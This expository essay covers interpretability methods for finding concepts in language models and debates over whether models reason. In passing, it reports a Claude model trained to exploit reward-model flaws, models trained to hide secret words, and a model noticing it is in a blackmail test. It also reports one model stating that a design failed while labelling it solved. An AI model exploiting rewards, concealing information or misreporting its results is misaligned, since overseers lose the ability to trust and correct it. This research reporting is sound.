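With 40 passages, the standard error of a chance-level probe's accuracy is about 8 percentage points, so a probe with a true accuracy of 60% would usually look no better than guessing. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), which studies answers that models know but fail to produce, ran into this problem. Only one of eight probes for such a state clearly beat chance, and one would be expected to do so by luck. But some groups contained as few as 18 examples, so the paper calls the question "underpowered,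 not settled negative". As a positive control, researchers can run the same probe, with the same number of passages, on a Russian-trained model that demonstrably uses the distinction. If the probe fails there too, its failure on the English model is not evidence that the English model lacks the distinction.

The model may also encode the concept in a form the probe can't read, as the Othello model did with the colours of discs. Write a disc's colour as c = ±1 and the colour of the player to move as t = ±1. The model encodes the product ct, which is 1 if the disc belongs to that player, and the colour is

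c = (ct) · t

A linear probe can't multiply two stored values, so it can miss a concept that depends on their product. Researchers can test for such a concept with non-linear probes and with probes for related properties. However, a flexible probe might compute the shade from the words "sky" and "noon" even if the model doesn't, so researchers need to check that the probe does better on the trained model's layers than on the embeddings alone or on a randomised model.

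The vectors in the earliest layers together determine the input text, so a powerful enough probe could recover anything the text implies. Saying that a model lacks a concept can therefore only mean that the model doesn't put the information into a form its later layers can use. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that if all attempted probes fail, this is strong evidence that the information is missing, though further evidence could overturn it. The evidence is stronger when the probes are more varied.

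A probe may also miss a concept because it is applied at the wrong layer or position. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) studied versions of Qwen3-8B that had learned to keep a word secret. Its method, which describes a vector in text, recovered six of the words more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24, the layer it was trained on. The descriptions also mentioned the secret far more often for vectors at the start of a reply than for vectors elsewhere. Averaging vectors over w positions reduces a signal present at only one of them to 1/w of its strength, and averaging over more positions made the secret words harder to recover. But it made it easier to detect that a model had invented facts, because that signal was present throughout the invented passage.

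Researchers should therefore search layers and positions separately and in groups. Testing 100 positions at each of 32 layers takes 3,200 tests, and about 160 of those would pass by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Correcting for this requires stronger evidence from each test, and so more data.

Finally, a model may represent the shade only when it matters, so the test passages should include tasks that depend on it, such as deciding whether two shirts match. Asking the model directly isn't enough. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B for the native language of people who had written essays in English. For almost every phrasing of the question, it was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own vectors than when it read the essays. This suggests a usage limit, although the model that wrote the descriptions may have added its own inferences.

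### What would justify the word "lacks"

A proof can replace the search when the limit is expressive. For example, a token provably can't score highest on its own if its output weights are an average of other tokens' weights. Proving that training won't produce a representation is much harder. Arguing that the concept wouldn't improve the model's predictions isn't enough. The small transformers trained on grid walks still represented squares with identical next moves differently, because their architecture made position easy to compute.

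Controlled training can fill part of this gap. Researchers would train two groups of models with the same design, using several random seeds for each. Both groups would get the same text, except that one group's copy would have every trace of the distinction between light and dark blue removed. Researchers would then run the same tests on both groups. Finding the distinction only in the models trained on the full text would show that the tests can detect it and would link the difference to the training text.

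Researchers could then intervene on the models to check whether the probes had missed a difference that affects their answers. In the models trained without the distinction, they could erase any remaining difference between the representations of light-blue and dark-blue passages. If answers about shade get no worse, the models weren't using that difference. Researchers could also insert a difference, for example one translated from the other group's vectors. If the answers improve, the later layers can use the concept and only the representation was missing. If the answers don't improve, the result is ambiguous, since the inserted vector may be in the wrong form.

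The two-hop experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes close to this design. The model couldn't use some facts as a second step. Training its upper layers directly on those facts fixed many of the failures, which supports the claim that those layers had lacked the facts in a usable form.

For the shades of blue, such experiments could show at most that models of this design, trained on this text, form no usable representation of the difference strong enough for these tests to detect. This is a weaker claim than saying an English-trained model can't tell the shades apart.

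### What sparse autoencoders leave out

A sparse autoencoder offers what looks like a shortcut. If it lists a model's features, researchers could check whether the concept is on the list. But the list doesn't account for everything in the vector, which is

x = x̂ + e

where x̂ is the sum of the listed features and e is the reconstruction error. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict e from x with a linear map. Depending on the autoencoder, this explained between 15 and 72% of the variation in e, which suggests that some of the error consists of ordinary features missing from the list. In the middle layers they studied most closely, the part that the map couldn't predict stayed about the same size as the lists grew, provided the number of active features stayed the same. Longer lists may therefore never remove it. Both parts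 of the error affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the error contains information that the model uses. Before calling a concept absent, researchers should at least run a probe on e.

Even a long list of a model's features can leave out common knowledge that the model has. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, but only about 60% of the boroughs had a corresponding feature in a list of 34 million.

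Training can also merge features. Suppose that "dark blue" and "uniform" always occur together in the autoencoder's training text, each with strength f, along perpendicular directions d₁ and d₂ of length 1. Representing them as two features adds 2λf to the training loss, where λ is the weight on using few features. A single merged feature along (d₁ + d₂)/√2 gives the same reconstruction but adds only about 1.41λf. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate such a pair without further assumptions.

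The lists also vary from run to run. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each feature with its closest counterpart and counted it as shared if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per list, only 30% were shared. Across nine runs on the smaller Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in each list appeared in none of the others. Some of these had clear meanings, such as common words in legal language.

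A missing feature may still be present in another form. Suppose one list contains three perpendicular directions d₁, d₂ and d₃, and another contains

(2d₁ + 2d₂ − d₃)/3, (2d₁ − d₂ + 2d₃)/3 and (−d₁ + 2d₂ + 2d₃)/3

These are also perpendicular and have length 1, but none has a cosine above 0.67 with any of the original three. By Paulo and Belrose's criterion the two lists share no features, although both describe the same three-dimensional space. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that this happens in practice, using 96 autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. These unstable features differed between runs but covered similar spaces. Removing them did much less harm to the model's predictions than removing stable ones. Comparing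 the spaces from several runs is therefore a better test of whether a concept is absent than looking for a particular feature in one list.

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well and still give an unreliable list of features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was nearly as good, but in one setup on Gemma-2-2B only 2% of the features closely matched those from the 500-million-token run. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

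### Describing a vector in text

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, replace the list of features with ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model they want to study:

1. They take a vector h from one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the model, and scale it to length 1.
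2. They insert the vector into a fixed prompt in place of one token's embedding. The first copy, the *verbalizer*, writes a description of it in a few short paragraphs.
3. The second copy, the *reconstructor*, contains only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads the description but not the original text, and a learned linear map turns its last vector into a reconstruction ĥ.
4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, which rewards descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

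Nothing in this objective requires readable text. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each vector, and afterwards penalise the verbalizer for moving too far from that style. They measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − average ‖h − ĥ‖² / average ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average vector. An FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The summaries alone lead to about 0.3 to 0.4, and the full training to 0.6 to 0.8.

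The descriptions don't seem to contain a private code, since translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly. They can also reveal what a model plans to write. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", the description mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, reconstructed vectors from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own vector. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

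But a false description can still produce a good reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine a vector described as responding to "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as being "the model deciding to soften bad news". The two words may be enough to identify the vector. Replacing the claim about softening bad news with one about estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstruction. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) likewise points out that the objective doesn't penalise false additions that leave the reconstruction unchanged. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims about the input text hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. They advise looking for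 recurring themes and confirming them by other means.

### When the description leaves something out

An FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, but this doesn't mean that 30% of the model's concepts can't be put into words. Some of the variance could be unexplained because the description has to fit into about 500 tokens, or because either copy may not have learned to do its part well. Even a small unexplained remainder could include something important, since the part of the vector that carried silent reasoning steps in Claude accounted for less than a tenth of the variance.

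Bazzani and Mossing give three reasons why a description might omit something useful. The vector may not contain it, which could explain why none of their improvements helped to reveal the age of a blog's author. The vector may contain it, but including it in the description may barely improve reconstruction. With longer training, descriptions mentioned fewer plausible methods for solving maths problems even as reconstruction improved. Or the verbalizer may still be learning to report it, as with the secret words, which it got better at revealing for most of training. Bazzani and Mossing improved results on most of their tests by letting the verbalizer read 28 layers and a summary of earlier positions, and by briefly rewarding accurate claims, so many of the earlier omissions were failures of the method.

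Whether researchers find a concept can depend on which layer they examine, as it did with a concept planted in Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers had trained the model to exploit known flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined it with tools trained on ordinary text that didn't mention these flaws. A natural language autoencoder just before the model's midpoint revealed the general concept of reward-model bias, but another, two thirds of the way through the model, revealed only particular habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. A sparse autoencoder at the earlier layer also had features for individual habits but not for the general concept. Without the earlier natural language autoencoder, researchers might have concluded that the model had learned only a set of unrelated habits.

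The method even missed things that a model wrote openly. In a test of whether it would blackmail an engineer, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes remarked that the situation looked like a test. Descriptions of its vectors mentioned this less often than the model did, even at tokens next to the remark. The researchers read only 50 random tokens from replies thousands of tokens long. If 1% of tokens revealed the suspicion, a random sample of 50 would include none of them about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰).

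### Concepts without a human word

A description can also fail because people have no word for what the model represents. A phrase is often enough, as "light blue" is for *goluboj*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the harder possibility that a model holds information it can't express in language at all. For example, a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to name the trigger even when other methods detect it.

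Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example of a method that researchers recognised only after studying a network. A small transformer had learned to add numbers on a clock with p hours, where the count starts again after p. People would add the numbers and subtract p if necessary. The transformer instead represented the numbers a and b as angles and, in simplified form, gave each possible answer c a score of

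cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

for several whole numbers k. The score is highest when c is the right answer. Nobody had expected a network to add this way, but the mathematics was familiar, so researchers could explain it once they had found it.

Schut and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can learn new concepts from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They extracted directions from its internal vectors and kept those that seemed new compared with human games and that another network could learn from examples. They then showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves, and all four did better afterwards on new positions of the same kind. This suggests that experts can learn something from a network's internals without having a word for it. But four players are a small sample, and finding the right moves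 doesn't show that a player has acquired the same concept. The researchers also excluded the concepts that might be hardest to teach, because they kept only those that another network could learn.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining new words that people and models can share. They add a token to a model's vocabulary and train only its embedding. In their demonstrations, one new word made a model give longer answers and another made its answers more varied. This shows that a new word can control a behaviour precisely. But people already have concepts of length and variety, so the demonstrations don't show that people can learn an unfamiliar concept from a model this way.

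### Could people understand every concept a model uses?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a concept *alien* if a model's computation depends on it but people can't translate it into terms they understand. An unfamiliar concept isn't alien if a good explanation could make it clear. They conjecture that alien concepts play little or no part in what matters about a model's behaviour, and call this the *principle of explanatory optimism*. In the strong version, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class", and in the weak version, they can understand most of it. They don't argue that either version is true, but they think interpretability can't succeed unless at least the weak one is.

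The conjecture draws on an analogy to computers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, so perhaps people with enough time, notes and tools could understand any comparable intelligence. But a person can follow a computation without understanding it. In principle, someone could work through a model's forward pass with pencil and paper and still not know why the model chose its answer.

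A second objection is that an explanation may be too long for anyone to grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, in that a good explanation is much shorter than what it explains. Most possible tables of data can't be compressed much, because there are far fewer short descriptions than tables. Fewer than one in 500 tables of n bits have a description at least 10 bits shorter. If some behaviour depends on a million unrelated exceptions, people might understand each one and still have no explanation of the whole that is short enough to grasp.

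Optimists can reply that trained models, unlike random tables, handle new inputs, which requires them to have found regularities, and that the principle covers only intelligences with "implicit explanatory knowledge". But Ayonrinde and Jaburi haven't yet defined this class. Until someone does, a defender could make the principle impossible to refute by excluding any model that people fail to understand. The weak version also needs a measure of "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest variance explained, but a small share of the variance can determine an important decision.

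Successful cases don't settle the question either, because researchers mostly publish explanations of what they managed to understand. They also can't identify an alien concept by failing to explain it, since a better explanation may turn up later. To prove that a concept is alien, they would have to show that no explanation short enough for a person exists. No general method can calculate the length of the shortest description of an arbitrary object, so proving this for even one concept would be very hard.

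## What do these limits imply for claims about reasoning?

Some people infer from limits on what a language model can compute that it can't reason. In its simplest form, the argument is:

1. A language model produces each token in one forward pass, and some problems are too hard for any single pass.
2. Reasoning requires solving problems of that kind.
3. So language models cannot reason.

The first premise is well supported, although for tasks such as tracking a ball under five cups it rests on an unproved conjecture about circuits. The second is too strong. If all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, concluding that Socrates is mortal takes very few steps, and most people would call it reasoning. The premise becomes plausible if it is weakened to the claim that *some* reasoning is too hard for a single pass, but then the argument only shows that a single pass can't do all reasoning.

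The conclusion also doesn't follow, because it generalizes from a single forward pass to the whole model. With enough written steps, a transformer can in principle carry out any algorithm. If a model can also run programs, or if software calls it thousands of times on parts of a problem, we can infer even less about the whole system from the limits of a single pass. A sceptic can reply that the program, or the engineer who divided up the problem, did some of the reasoning. That is a fair point, but theorems about forward passes don't settle who deserves credit for the reasoning.

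Problem length also limits what models can do. In Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations*, Binghui Peng, who helped prove some of the theorems, explains that larger models can solve harder problems, but problems can always grow further. The same is true for people. Nobody can multiply two 1,000-digit numbers in their head, but we don't conclude from this that people can't reason.

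### One layer for each level of logic?

Cochran (2025) argues in *On the Limits of Hierarchically Embedded Logic in Classical Neural Networks* that the limit is stricter, with each layer adding at most one level of logic. Level 0 contains simple statements, and each higher level contains statements about those in the levels below, such as how many of them are true. Cochran claims that a network with n layers can't represent everything at level n + 1.

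The argument starts with a single layer of w nodes, which supposedly can't tell whether at least w + 1 statements are true, because it can combine only w of them. But one node in an ordinary neural network can add up any number of inputs. If xᵢ is 1 when statement i is true and 0 when it is false, a single node can check whether

x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≥ w + 1

The result therefore depends on assuming that each node can handle only one statement. That assumption would be more plausible if the layer first had to compute whether each statement was true. But a transformer applies the same layer at every token position, so it can compute more values as the text gets longer.

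Cochran tries to extend the argument to more layers by concluding that a network that can't evaluate certain statements can't count the true ones either. This doesn't follow, since a network that can't evaluate a statement could still register that exactly one of the statement and its negation is true. The argument also never adds a layer to the network, so it doesn't show what a deeper one could do.

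Cochran accepts that a network can imitate higher levels of logic when the number of cases is limited. The remaining claim is that a complex enough object will exceed the capacity of any finite network. This is equally true of any finite computer or brain.

### Multiplication and the zebra puzzle

Other sceptical arguments start from models' errors. Quanta Magazine describes tests from 2023 in which Nouha Dziri and colleagues gave models problems that combine many small steps. GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time, but two four-digit numbers only 4% of the time. In the "zebra puzzle", the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house, what pet they own and so on. GPT-4 solved every version with two houses and two attributes per house, 10% of those with four of each, and none with five of each.

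Dziri's team also trained GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplication problems. The model then did very well on new problems of the same sizes. The training data included products of two three-digit numbers and of a two-digit and a four-digit number, but the model got only 2% right when multiplying a four-digit number by a three-digit one. Dziri concluded that it had not learned the underlying algorithm.

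That conclusion seems right for this model, but it describes a learning limit. Constant-depth circuits with majority gates can multiply, so the theorems about single passes don't explain the failure. Later work on addition suggests that part of the problem was keeping track of each digit's position. Tom Goldstein and colleagues gave a model extra information about position and trained it on 20-digit numbers. It added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy, compared with about 3% for a model without that information.

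### *The Illusion of Thinking*

By 2025, developers were training *reasoning models* to write long chains of thought before answering. *The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple study by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), tested several of these models on puzzles that can be made gradually harder. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

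The reasoning models did better than ordinary models on puzzles of medium difficulty, but their accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also began writing less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the algorithm didn't help. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* took the results as evidence that even the latest models could not reason reliably beyond what they had been trained on.

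In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) raised two main objections. The first was that some puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, actors and their agents share a boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle is impossible for six or more pairs, but Apple's researchers had counted every failure against the models. The second objection was that models sometimes stopped listing moves because the list was getting too long. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models nearly always succeeded. But Lawsen ran only a few trials, and programs for this puzzle are common enough that the models may have memorised one.

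Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the impossible puzzles and the largest towers, but defended their main result. With eight disks, the models typically made their first mistake around move 40 of 255. By Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the full solution takes about 2,550 tokens, far below the limit of 64,000, so the models hadn't run out of space when they made that mistake.

A replication supported one side on Tower of Hanoi and the other on river crossing. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, and it still began to fail at around eight disks. But it reliably solved river crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It also had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, where the models Apple tested had mostly failed. The hard cases were four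 or five pairs with a boat for three, which have very few solutions.

### Why accuracy can collapse

A sudden drop in accuracy looks as if the model has stopped reasoning. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) use such drops as a test of whether models reason. They expect accuracy to decline gradually in models that follow real algorithms and abruptly in models that rely on learned shortcuts. They report abrupt drops across nine kinds of puzzle, in tests of models that included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

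But a formula in the same paper shows that the test doesn't work. If a model gets each move right with probability p, its chance of completing L moves without a mistake is about

p^L

The table shows what this means for a model that gets 99.9% of its moves right, however large the tower is.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
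| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

The method and its reliability are the same in every row. Accuracy collapses because each extra disk doubles the number of moves.

A constant error rate doesn't fully explain Apple's results, though. A model that typically slips after about 40 moves should finish the 31-move puzzle with five disks only about half the time, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved it. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small errors in attention add up over a long task and cause a wrong token once their total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: r, the level of noise, and q, roughly the number of plausible wrong answers competing with the right one. For q = 2, the accuracy on a task of length c is

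1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

With r = 0.0001, this gives an accuracy of 98% for tasks of length 50, falling steeply to 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200.

The formula fitted most of the results from about 200,000 prompts, covering eight tasks and three models from 2025. The tasks included multiplication and a version of the Tower of Hanoi in which the prompt gave a simple rule for each move. Raju and Netrapalli conclude that accumulated noise explains these failures better than a collapse of reasoning or a lack of expressive power. They inferred the noise from accuracy without measuring it inside the models, so other causes could produce the same curve. But when they labelled each digit with its place, which should help attention find the right digit, Gemini 2.5 Flash multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did without labels.

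If the problem is occasional mistakes, checking each step should solve it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system that completed the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. For every move, it made separate calls to a language model until one answer was k votes ahead of any other, and it discarded replies with warning signs such as bad formatting. If each call is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the right move with probability

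pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If each call gives the correct move with probability p = 0.99, making one call per move has practically no chance of completing the puzzle. Repeating the call until one answer leads by four votes raises the chance to about 99%, if the errors are independent. Small models without special reasoning training were good enough. The researchers divided the task into single moves themselves, so the result shows that such a system can reliably carry out a plan, but not that it can find one.

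*The Illusion of Thinking* found a real weakness in the models of early 2025, but its results don't show that those models couldn't reason. They are also weak evidence about current models, which are several generations newer. Some of the puzzles had already become easier for models by early 2026. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro succeed at planning tasks with stacked blocks, which resemble another of Apple's puzzles.

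### Does a model notice that a problem is impossible?

The unsolvable river crossings suggest that a better test is whether a model rejects a problem with no solution. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, gave 12 recent models engineering problems in which a steel beam carried more than it could bear or a disk spun fast enough to burst. The models had to calculate several quantities and label the reply "solved" or "cannot solve".

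GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 70 impossible designs, some of which exceeded the limit by only 0.01%. The older Claude Opus 5 rejected just 1 of 20 impossible beams in the main test, even though it calculated the limit very accurately when asked only for that. In some replies it wrote that the load was too high and still reported the problem as solved. When Yang and Wang asked only whether a design was feasible, Opus 5 rejected all 40 new impossible designs, including ones it accepted when asked for a full answer.

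This is a clear usage limit. The reply format may have contributed, because each beam had one label for four quantities, three of which had valid values even beyond the breaking point. Identifying the limit requires both the full answers and the yes-or-no answers, since a reader might conclude from the full answers alone that Opus 5 couldn't judge feasibility, and would see no problem in the yes-or-no answers alone.

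### Does it matter how a model gets the answer?

Even a correct answer may come from a method that people wouldn't call reasoning. Nikankin and colleagues (2024), whom Raju and Netrapalli cite, propose that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many partial rules that each cover some cases. According to Millière and Buckner, researchers have found that the transformer that learned Othello similarly tracks the board with a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflict, rather than with one consistent algorithm.

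Other networks use a single general method that no person would think of. For example, the small transformer used cosines to add numbers on a clock, and its method works for every pair of numbers.

The two kinds of method could also work together. For 36 + 27, one rule might estimate that the answer is between 59 and 67, while a clock with ten hours adds the last digits, 6 and 7, and gives 3. Only 63 fits both results. A model may also switch methods. Raju and Netrapalli's formula completely failed to fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's ordinary addition, but it fitted once they told the model which steps to follow. They suspect that the model normally adds numbers of different lengths in different ways.

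How general a method is seems to matter more than whether it is familiar to people. Millière and Buckner draw on a distinction between computations that depend on particular content, such as continuing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat", and computations that apply the same procedure whatever the content. The clock method is of the second kind, as is a mechanism that Wu and colleagues (2025) found in a transformer trained to trace variables through short programs. Given "a = 5, b = a, c = b", the value of c is 5, and the network followed such chains in the same way whatever the names and values were. It relied on shallow shortcuts early in training and developed the general procedure later.

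A large set of partial rules is a weaker candidate for reasoning, because it may fail where no rule applies or where rules conflict. But content also affects how people reason. Millière and Buckner note that people, like language models, are more likely to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion is believable. If reasoning had to be free of any influence from content, most human reasoning wouldn't qualify either.

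Reading a model's chain of thought isn't enough to tell which method the model used. According to Millière and Buckner, whether the written steps are valid can have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is right, and some models did better after training on invalid steps. The steps can help the model compute an answer without accurately describing how it did so.

### The argument from new mathematics

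In 2026, AI systems settled major open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, such as VP versus VNP. This supports the opposite argument, that these systems can reason, because proving such results takes reasoning.

The results refute the idea that systems built on language models have a low ceiling. Memorised answers can't explain them, since nobody had written these proofs before. Millière and Buckner describe a more sophisticated sceptical position, that models succeed only on tasks sufficiently similar to their training examples. New proofs make this harder to defend. A sceptic can still say that each proof combined familiar techniques, but human proofs usually do too. The claim is testable only if the sceptic specifies in advance how similar the tasks must be.

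But the results don't refute the limits on a single pass. A system that searches for a proof can write out long arguments, discard those that fail and try again. Suppose each attempt has an independent probability q of producing a correct proof, and a proof checker rejects all the wrong ones. After n attempts, the chance of having a proof is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For q = 0.01 and n = 500, the chance of at least one success is more than 99%. One mistake ruins a long list of Tower of Hanoi moves, but here 499 failures don't matter if one attempt passes the checker. A system can therefore solve an open problem and still be unreliable on any single attempt. The checker alone doesn't explain the success, though. If a system produced random symbols, q would be practically zero, so even a 1% chance of proving a hard theorem needs an explanation.

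A correct proof also doesn't show how the model found it, or how well the model would do in a field where answers are harder to check.

### What philosophers count as reasoning

Much of the disagreement over whether language models reason comes from different definitions of "reasoning", several of which Millière and Buckner describe. Under the most demanding, a reasoner must hold beliefs and must take its premises to justify its conclusion. If language models have no beliefs, they can't reason in this sense, even if they can prove theorems. A less demanding definition requires applying a rule of logic that holds for any subject to sentence-like representations. The most inclusive definition also counts general procedures that work on other kinds of representations, such as maps, so it allows for reasoning in animals.

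Millière and Buckner think the case that language models reason is weak under the first definition. Under the more inclusive definitions, they see growing evidence that transformers can reason, at least in principle. Their paper predates the mathematical results of autumn 2026, which strengthen the behavioural evidence but don't show whether models have beliefs.

None of these definitions requires a reasoner to be able to take a particular number of steps. Limits on depth therefore determine which problems a model can reason through without writing out intermediate steps, not whether it reasons at all.

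In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly objects to calling language models "pattern matchers". Like the redescription fallacy, the label confuses what training rewards with the system it produces. Kelly compares it to explaining a river as "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't predict where the river will run. The label also doesn't describe the reusable procedures that interpretability research has found inside models.

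But Kelly thinks models encode patterns of reasoning without standing in a reasoner's relation to evidence, and so doesn't conclude that they are reasoners. Training preserves how people write when they cite evidence, but not the connection between a particular claim and its evidence. This is a serious concern for a historical claim, where a plausible footnote doesn't show that the model relied on the source. It matters less for a computer-checked proof, because anyone can verify the steps without knowing what produced them.

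### Judging a claim about reasoning

Anyone who reads that a model can or can't reason can ask:

- **What was the system?** It could be a single forward pass, a model that writes out its steps, or a larger system with tools and repeated attempts.
- **How long were the problems?** A theorem about arbitrarily long inputs doesn't predict failure at any particular length.
- **Was the test fair?** The problems need to have solutions, unless rejecting impossible ones is the point, and the answer has to fit the space and format allowed.
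- **How reliable was each step?** A low score on a long task can come from rare mistakes, and a success can come from many attempts with a good checker.
- **Could the model have used a shortcut?** Changing the names, numbers and length of a problem helps to detect memorised answers and narrow rules.
- **What does "reasoning" mean here?** A definition that people would fail, or that no test could ever show a model to meet, won't settle much.
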